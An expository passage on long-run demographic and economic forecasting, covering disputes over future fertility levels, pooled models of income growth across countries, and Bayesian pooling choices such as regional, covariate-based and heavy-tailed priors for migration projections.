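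In *Terra Incognita* (August 2026), Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick argue that nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to 2.1 children per woman. They fit a single-factor model to 236 countries and territories, separating a component common to all of them from trends specific to each. The common component peaked in 1978, and the country-specific trends now drive fertility down. Of these trends, 219 are negative and none is levelling off. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) reproduces the paper's abstract.

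This and the UN's list of 39 recoveries can both be true because they measure different things. The UN counts a place as recovered if its fertility has ever risen twice in a row from a low level, while Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's model estimates the underlying direction up to 2023. Only 17 of the model's 236 trends are not negative, so at least 22 of the 39 places on the UN's list are declining according to the model. The more recent direction is better evidence about the next decade. It is weaker evidence about 2100, because fertility cannot fall forever and a current decline is little guide to where it will stop.

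Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also assume that fertility will settle at some level rather than simply extending the trends, but they choose the levels by judgement and put most of them below the UN's mean of 1.62. In their conclusion, which Sawyer (2026) reproduces in *New Paper*, they say they don't know whether fertility will recover, and their best guess is a small rebound when postponement ends. They think East Asia will probably stay near 1 and Latin America around 1.2, while Northern Europe might hold near 1.5. They think only very religious societies are likely to sustain 1.8.

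They tentatively suggest "modernity itself" as an explanation, meaning a society of large organisations and formal credentials that makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. Because women have whole numbers of children, small changes in how many stop early can have a large effect on the average. Suppose that of 100 women, 10 have no children, 20 have one, 50 have two and 20 have three. The average is 1.8. If the numbers change to 25, 30, 35 and 10, the average drops to 1.3, although nearly half the women still have at least two children. The example makes very low rates easy to imagine, but by the same arithmetic the average would rise if a few more women had a second or third child.

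The Marginal Revolution post suggests another explanation, that birth control lowers fertility after long delays. That would change the long-run forecast, because the fall in fertility should slow once nearly everyone who wants contraception has it. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick say they chose their explanation largely because the others failed to fit. Their explanation is too speculative to determine a common centre for the next 75 years.

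Past forecasts give the sceptics some support. Alkema and colleagues tested their model by fitting it to data up to 1995 and projecting the next 15 years. If the model had been unbiased, half of the outcomes would have fallen above the median projection and 10 per cent below the 80 per cent interval.

| Period | Outcomes above the median | Outcomes below the 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 33% | 19% |
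| 2000–2005 | 37% | 19% |
| 2005–2010 | 39% | 11% |

The model projected fertility that was too high in most countries, although the bias was shrinking by the last period. Most of these countries were still in the decline phase, so the errors mainly concern how fast fertility falls and don't directly test the level at which it settles.

### Nine billion people or ten

The two views lead to different peaks in world population. The UN projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in 2084, while Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect about 9 billion around 2056. According to the news report *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*, their result is close to the UN's low scenario, which peaks at 8.95 billion in 2053. That scenario subtracts half a child from the medium fertility projection in every country, and the UN attaches no probability to it.

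In a model with mostly independent errors, such a large shortfall everywhere at once is very unlikely. But an error in the common centre doesn't cancel out across countries. If the 39 recovered places give too high a centre, projections for all countries that have yet to recover will be too high. The UN's intervals include the statistical uncertainty in estimating the centre from those 39 places, but not the possibility that they are the wrong places to estimate it from.

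Even so, the long-run centre probably accounts for only a minority of the disagreement about the date of the peak. With a persistence of 0.89, lowering a country's long-run level by 0.4 lowers its expected fertility by only 0.2 after 30 years and 0.33 after 75. The population in 2056 depends more on current fertility and how quickly it falls in countries still in the decline phase. *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (IMF, 2025) gives a 2050 population of 8.9 billion if world fertility is 1.61 and more than 10 billion if it is 2.59.

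The evidence that current fertility is below the UN's figures is fairly strong. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that 37 countries recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 per cent. They put world fertility in 2026 at no more than 2.19, compared with the UN's 2.23, and the global replacement level at about 2.2. They warn that these differences are smaller than the likely errors in the data. The 37 countries account for only about an eighth of the world's births, and countries that publish birth figures quickly may differ from the rest. The comparison does show that the UN's projections started too high for some countries, an error that new data can correct without settling the dispute about 2100.

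New data will settle that argument slowly. Suppose the true long-run level is either 1.62 or 1.2. After ten years, the expected rate for any one country differs by only 0.09 children between the two assumptions, while random shocks have a standard deviation of 0.13. Averaging over 39 countries would make the difference easy to see if their errors were independent. But with a correlation of 0.11 between countries, the starting value that Fosdick and Raftery estimated for low-fertility pairs, the average has a standard error of about 0.05. Even in 2035, the evidence for one level over the other would probably fall just short of two standard errors.

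## Can countries be pooled without a single common centre?

The dispute over low fertility is about where a single common centre should lie. Forecasters can also relax the assumption of a single centre by giving regions their own centres, letting the centre depend on a country's characteristics, or choosing a shared distribution that pulls less on countries far from the rest. Long-run economic growth is a good test of these options because income per head keeps rising, so countries have no fixed level to return to, and rich and poor countries have stayed so far apart that it looks doubtful they will all converge.

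### A centre that moves

Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, modelled income per head in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. They wanted projections for the century or more that estimates of climate damage require. The countries produce 96 per cent of world output, but fewer than half have data from before 1950. To keep recessions from looking like changes in long-run growth, Müller and colleagues removed all movements shorter than about 15 years. Their model has two main equations:

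log income = F_t + D_{c,t}

D_{c,t} = μ + a_c × G_{g,t} + u_{c,t}

F_t is a factor common to all countries, tied closely to average income in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Its growth rate drifts slowly around a long-run average of about 1.9 per cent a year. D is country c's distance from that factor, and consists of a constant μ, a factor G that the country shares with the other members of its group g (to a degree set by a_c), and a country-specific part u.

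The constant μ is the same for every country, so the model still has a single common centre, although it rises with F. The estimate of μ is −0.63, which puts the centre at about 53 per cent of the OECD average. In the very long run, the model's projections for both Australia and Liberia converge to that level.

Each country's deviation fades at a mixture of two speeds, with half-lives between 25 and 800 years, and these speeds differ across countries. The model uses data from all countries to estimate how common each of 100 possible combinations is. A country with a short record therefore gets speeds typical of the others, but the shared distribution need not be normal and can have several peaks.

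The next table gives the median half-life for eight countries. The last column assumes that the gap shrinks at a constant rate.

| Country | Half-life in years | Share of today's gap left after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 461 | 86% |
| United States | 413 | 85% |
| Belgium | 394 | 84% |
| China | 222 | 73% |
| Madagascar | 214 | 72% |
| Singapore | 185 | 69% |
| Russia | 138 | 61% |
| Liberia | 70 | 37% |

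The countries that barely converge are mostly rich ones that stay rich. The median half-life is 338 years in the OECD and 211 years elsewhere. Selection explains part of this difference, since countries belong to the OECD partly because they have stayed rich. Across all 113 countries, 90 per cent of the half-lives lie between 78 and 502 years. The record covers 118 years, less than a third of the American half-life, so the data can't show whether the United States would converge at all, and the prior strongly influences such estimates.

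The model also estimates which countries belong together. It allows for 25 groups, which can belong to 10 larger ones. Müller and colleagues then linked countries whose long-run deviations had a correlation above 0.25. This produced six clusters of three or more countries, including former Soviet-bloc countries, English-speaking countries, ten European countries and 45 low- and middle-income countries, mainly in Africa and Latin America. Another 24 countries had no links. The clusters are mostly plausible, although Panama is grouped with Asian countries that have grown quickly in recent decades.

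Members of a group share long swings around the common centre, but the group has no permanent centre of its own. If the group's shared factor has a half-life of several centuries, the lack of a permanent group centre hardly matters for a forecast of 2100, because the members converge toward one another fairly quickly while the group as a whole barely moves relative to the rest of the world.

### How much does pooling narrow the forecasts?

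Müller and colleagues also made single-country forecasts with the same equations and priors, treating the data for all other countries as missing. The single-country intervals were usually much wider than the pooled ones. They show the difference for each country but give no average. The migration tests did not include this kind of comparison.

Without pooling, the median forecast had South Korea more than six times as rich as the United States in 100 years and the Central African Republic still getting poorer. For many low-income countries, the 67 per cent interval included half a century of stagnation or collapse. Pooling hardly changed the forecasts for Denmark and Ecuador.

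The pooled intervals are still very wide. For average American growth over the next 100 years, the 67 per cent interval runs from 0.7 to 2.6 per cent a year, which would raise income per head to between 2 and 13 times its current level. The average interval across all countries is 2.2 percentage points wide. After a century, income at the top of an interval that wide would be about nine times income at the bottom. The published version, *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2022), also concludes that pooling narrows the intervals but leaves them very wide.

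Adding countries can't remove much of this uncertainty because they all share one common factor. The width of the intervals depends heavily on how much the factor's underlying growth rate drifts, and 118 years of data provide almost no information about that drift. In the main version, the 67 per cent interval for the factor's growth is 0.9 to 2.7 per cent a year. It narrows to 1.3 to 2.6 per cent with a prior that favours half as much drift, and widens to 0.5 to 2.9 per cent with one that favours 50 per cent more.

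Narrower intervals are better only if outcomes still fall inside them. When Müller and colleagues fitted the model to data up to 1977 and forecast the next 20 years, 57 per cent of countries' outcomes, measured relative to the common factor, fell in the lowest quarter of their forecast distributions. A well-calibrated model would put 25 per cent there. The debt crises and stagnation of the 1980s in Latin America and Africa probably explain much of the difference. Forecasts starting in 1987 did much better, with 30 per cent in the lowest quarter after 20 years. For those starting in 1997, the share was only 12 per cent.

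### Fast growth rarely lasts

The evidence for a common centre is stronger for growth rates than for levels of income. In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, Pritchett and Summers (2014) compared growth in income per head across decades since 1950 for up to 142 countries.

| Decades compared | Correlation of growth rates |
|---|---|
| Adjacent | 0.24 to 0.36 |
| One decade between them | 0.08 to 0.28 |
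| Two decades between them | −0.02 to 0.15 |

These correlations say something about the own-data weight. Suppose each country had a permanent growth rate and everything else was noise, independent from one decade to the next. The correlation between any two decades would then be

correlation = τ²/(τ² + v)

where τ is the spread of permanent growth rates between countries and v is the variance of the noise in one decade. The right-hand side is the weight that one decade of a country's own growth deserves. In the data, the correlation falls as the decades get further apart, so part of the correlation between neighbouring decades comes from booms and slumps that outlast a decade. The most distant pairs are the better guide to permanent differences, and they suggest a weight of no more than about 0.15.

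A longer boom deserves more weight. If the correlation is 0.15, three decades get a weight of 0.15/(0.15 + 0.85/3), or about 0.35. With a world average of 2 per cent, a country that has grown by 8 per cent a year for 30 years gets an estimated permanent growth rate of only 4.1 per cent. If the true correlation is zero, the estimate is 2 per cent.

Pritchett and Summers illustrated this with China and India, which many forecasters in 2014 expected to keep growing quickly. The two economists predicted each decade's growth from the previous decade's and from initial income.

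| Annual growth in income per head | China, 2013–2023 | China, 2023–2033 | India, 2013–2023 | India, 2023–2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 2000–2010 continues | 9.7% | 9.7% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Regression forecast | 5.0% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| Immediate return to world average | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

China's official statistics imply growth of 5 to 6 per cent a year for the first of these decades, much closer to the regression forecast than to a continuation of the boom.

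Most countries in the sample are much smaller than China and India, so Pritchett and Summers tested whether growth behaves differently in large countries. In data without China and India, growth was, if anything, less persistent in large countries. They also checked whether booms last longer than slumps. Between 1980 and 2011, countries growing faster than average kept, on average, 44 per cent of the difference into the next decade, while slow-growing countries kept 7 per cent. Even at 44 per cent, China's growth in the decade after 2013 would be only about 5 per cent.

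### Which centre suits China?

Countries' growth rates may share a common centre even if their income levels do not. In Müller and colleagues' data, 79 per cent of the countries in the poorest quarter in 1960–1988 were still there in 1989–2017, and none had reached the richer half. Pritchett and Summers similarly argue that a country's lasting features, such as its institutions or geography, affect how rich it is more than how fast it grows.

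The choice of long-run level matters a great deal for China. By 2017 its income was already near the common centre in Müller and colleagues' model, so the model projects that it will grow only as fast as the common factor, at about 1.9 per cent a year. In effect, the model forecasts that China will stop catching up at roughly half the average income of rich countries. A forecaster who thinks China's long-run level resembles that of Japan or South Korea would expect decades of further catching up. The correlations between decades can't show which assumption is right, because growth would slow under both. India was much poorer than China, so its growth can stay above average for longer even if both countries are heading for the same level.

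### One centre for two groups

An example with migration rates shows the effect of assuming a single centre when there are really two. Suppose 20 countries have long-run means around −2 per thousand and another 20 have means around +2. The spread within each group is 1.5, and each country's own estimate has a sampling variance of 20.5, as in the earlier examples with a persistence of 0.8.

A model with a single centre places that centre at zero, although only about one country in nine has a true mean within 0.5 of zero. The model estimates a between-country spread of 2.5, which gives a country's own data a weight of 0.23. The resulting estimates average −0.5 for the sending countries and +0.5 for the receiving countries, so they lose about three-quarters of the real difference between the groups.

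With separate pools, the centres are −2 and +2. The weight on each country's own data falls to 0.10 because countries within a group are so similar, but each estimate now moves toward a suitable centre. The improvement depends on how many countries are available to estimate each centre. The table gives the typical error in migrants per thousand, assuming the forecaster knows the spreads.

| Countries in each group | One pool | Two pools |
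|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

In practice the forecaster also has to estimate the spreads, which makes small pools less attractive than the table suggests. If the true within-group spread is 1.5, a range of two standard errors runs from zero to about 4 with 20 countries in the group. With five countries, the upper limit is about 6.

Groups in real data can easily be this small. *Homogeneity Pursuit of Panel Data with Sparsity* (2026) sorts countries by how their economic growth relates to variables such as household consumption, and finds three groups in Europe, of 12, 11 and 14 countries. Its results also show that a split can be useful for some parameters and wasteful for others. The share of household consumption has a negative coefficient in two of the groups, which could have been pooled for that variable.

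### Regional and nested centres

A forecaster can avoid choosing between one pool and several by adding a level. Each country's long-run mean comes from a distribution around its region's centre, and the regional centres come from a distribution around a world centre. The estimate of a regional centre is then itself a weighted average of the region's data and the world centre. If the region has n countries with equally precise records, the weight on its own data is

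r = τ_b²/(τ_b² + (τ_w² + v)/n)

where τ_b is the spread between regional centres and τ_w the spread within a region. If τ_b is 2 and the other numbers are as before, a region of 20 countries gets a weight of 0.78 and a region of three gets 0.35.

Nested centres protect small regions. If the world has many regions of three countries each, and the forecaster knows the world centre and the spreads, the typical error is 2.0 per thousand with nested centres, 2.2 with one world pool and 2.9 with separate regional pools. The method for subnational fertility described earlier works similarly, tying each region's fertility to a national path that the UN model has already pooled across countries.

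The drawback is that the model must estimate another spread, τ_b, from a small number of regions. If the regions are continents, there are only five or six, and Gelman found that the prior can determine the result with so few groups. Using more, smaller regions would improve the estimate of τ_b but leave fewer countries in each. The modeller also has to choose the boundaries, and it isn't obvious whether Mexico belongs with the United States or with Guatemala.

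A recent test on labour markets found no benefit from regional pools, but the pools were crude. *Forecasting with Bayesian Panel Vector Autoregressions Using the R Package bpvars* (Sanchez-Martinez and Woźniak, 2026) describes software built for the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, to forecast employment, unemployment and labour force participation in 189 countries. Each country has its own equations, which predict these rates and national output from their previous values. The main version of the model pulls every country's coefficients toward one global centre.

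Sanchez-Martinez and Woźniak compared this version, which has separate coefficients for each country and one global centre, with models that group countries by region or by income. Over 14 rounds of forecasts one year ahead, both groupings forecast worse. But the grouped models gave all countries in a group the same coefficients, which is complete pooling within the group. The comparison did not include another version the software offers, in which countries keep their own coefficients and only the centre differs between groups. Forecasts one year ahead would also reveal little about long-run levels.

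### Letting the data choose the groups

A forecaster can estimate which countries belong together instead of fixing the groups in advance. *Panel data models with randomly generated groups* (2025) treats the number of groups, the value for each group and the share of units in each as unknowns. *Inference methods for unit-specific coefficients in panel data models* (2026) assumes that all members of a group have identical coefficients. If they do, pooling within groups gives more precise estimates than fitting each unit separately.

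Noisy records make pooling attractive, but they also make it hard to sort countries into groups. In the two-group example, about a third of the sending countries have own estimates above zero, so sorting by sign would put them in the wrong pool and pull their forecasts toward a centre on the wrong side of zero. Müller and colleagues reduce this risk by redrawing group membership in every cycle of the simulation, so a country that could belong to either group gets a forecast that averages over both.

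A model can also use different pools for different parameters. Roshka (2026), in *Global Persistence, Local Residual Structure*, estimated one persistence value for a mixed set of 93 quarterly series, mostly investment by American firms, and modelled the remaining movements separately within each sector. This explained 0.677 of the variance in held-out years, compared with 0.630 when one model covered the remaining movements in all sectors, and 0.661 when persistence was estimated by sector too. On a more uniform set of 146 firms, splitting by sector brought no gain. The evidence comes mostly from firms rather than countries, but it fits the two-group example, in which splitting helps only if the groups differ.

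### A centre that depends on known characteristics

Groups are a coarse way to use what a forecaster knows about countries. The centre can instead depend on a measured characteristic x:

μ_c = α + β × x_c + the country's remaining difference

The model then pulls a country toward the level typical of countries with a similar x, and τ describes only the differences that x doesn't explain. If x is 1 for oil states and 0 for all others, the oil states get their own centre but share the estimate of τ with the rest of the world. The model therefore doesn't have to estimate τ from a small pool, but it still has only six countries from which to estimate the oil states' centre.

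*Bringing Age Back In* does something similar for migration by adjusting the data before pooling. Welch, Ševčíková and Raftery calculate an index of how many people in a country are at the ages when migration is most common, mainly 15 to 35. They use it to convert past migration rates to the age structure of 2020, fit Azose and Raftery's model to the converted rates, and convert the forecasts back using each country's projected age structure. Each country's actual rate therefore has its own centre, which changes over time, even though the converted rates share one.

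Suppose a country loses 6 people per thousand to emigration each year and gains 3 from immigration. By 2100, its own index has fallen by 30 per cent, and the index for the world, where its immigrants come from, has fallen by 15 per cent. If people of a given age are still as likely to move as before, emigration falls to 4.2 per thousand and immigration to 2.55, so the net loss falls from 3 to 1.65.

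The adjustment noticeably changes forecasts for the end of the century. Africa stays young for longer than other regions, and its median net loss rises from 6.3 million migrants to 10.5 million. Latin America ages quickly and goes from a net loss of 1.4 million to a net gain of 0.7 million. The adjustment hardly affected accuracy in the tests described earlier, but those tests covered at most 20 years. Age structures change slowly, so the tests can't show whether the adjustment improves these longer forecasts.

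A country's age structure is unusually convenient to use because forecasters can predict it, unlike the economic and political variables that Azose and Raftery left out. For example, almost everyone who will be between 15 and 35 in 2040 is already alive.

The relation between x and the centre can also change. Pritchett and Summers' regressions include initial income as a predictor of growth. Its coefficient is +0.003 for 1990–2000 but −0.006 for 2000–2010, which means that poorer countries grew faster in the later decade. In the latest data they had, this term added about 1.5 percentage points to China's predicted growth and 2 to India's. With the coefficient from a decade earlier, low income would have reduced both forecasts.

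A single characteristic does not account for every exception either. Welch and colleagues still needed special rules for the Gulf states, where temporary workers leave when their visas expire and younger ones replace them. Without these rules, the simulated workers would have stayed and grown old there.

### Distributions that leave outliers alone

Unlike all the methods so far, a heavy-tailed prior doesn't require the forecaster to know or estimate what unusual countries have in common. It keeps one centre but allows for a few countries very far from it, so it can pull the estimate for a country with an extreme record only slightly towards that centre. The heavy tails describe the distribution of countries' long-run means and are a separate choice from the t distribution for shocks, which Azose and Raftery tried and rejected.

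The simplest version is a mixture of two normal distributions. Suppose 95 per cent of countries come from a distribution with a spread of 4 and the other 5 per cent from one with a spread of 20, both centred on zero. For each country, the model calculates the probability that it belongs to the wide distribution and uses that probability to weight the average of the two pooled means. A country whose own estimate is 8 has only a 3 per cent probability of belonging to the wide distribution, so the model treats it almost like any other. The probability rises to 70 per cent for an estimate of 20 and to over 99 per cent for an estimate of 30.

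The horseshoe prior, which Carlos Carvalho, Nicholas Polson and James Scott developed around 2010, makes the same distinction more gradually. Each country gets its own multiplier on the spread:

μ_c ~ N(λ, τ² × k_c²)

The multipliers k_c come from a half-Cauchy distribution, which has many values near zero and a long tail of very large ones. The overall τ can therefore be small, which pulls most countries very close to the centre, while a large k_c lets the few that are clearly different stay far from it. The table compares the pooled means under a normal prior with a spread of 4 and a horseshoe prior with a τ of 1, both for a sampling variance of 20.5.

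| Own estimate | Normal prior | Mixture | Horseshoe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 15.9 | 17.3 |
| 30 | 13.2 | 28.5 | 28.5 |

These priors treat outliers much as the limited-translation rule does. *Heterogeneity-adaptive shrinkage estimation and inference for linear panel models* (2026) argues that the usual empirical Bayes approach gives too little prior probability to groups that differ greatly from the rest, and proposes a separate shrinkage weight for each group, chosen to minimise that group's expected error. The labour market model by Sanchez-Martinez and Woźniak estimates the thickness of the prior's tails, so the data can move the prior toward a normal or a t-like shape.

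Heavy tails raise the risk of mistaking noise for a real difference. A country's own estimate of 20 may come from an oil state or from a country that took in refugees during two of its 12 periods, and the prior treats both alike. If the second country's true mean is 5, the normal prior's estimate of 8.8 is much closer than the 16 or 17 from the other two priors. The share of outliers is also hard to estimate. If 5 per cent of 197 countries are outliers, the model has about ten cases for estimating how common such countries are and how far out they lie.

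The horseshoe is also a doubtful choice for long-run means, because it suits problems where most differences are near zero and a few are large. Countries' migration rates differ moderately almost everywhere, and the horseshoe would erase many of those differences. It fits better where a model must find a few important links among many possible ones. If every variable in the labour market model could depend on last year's value of every variable in every country, the model would have 756 variables and more than 570,000 coefficients, most of them probably close to zero.
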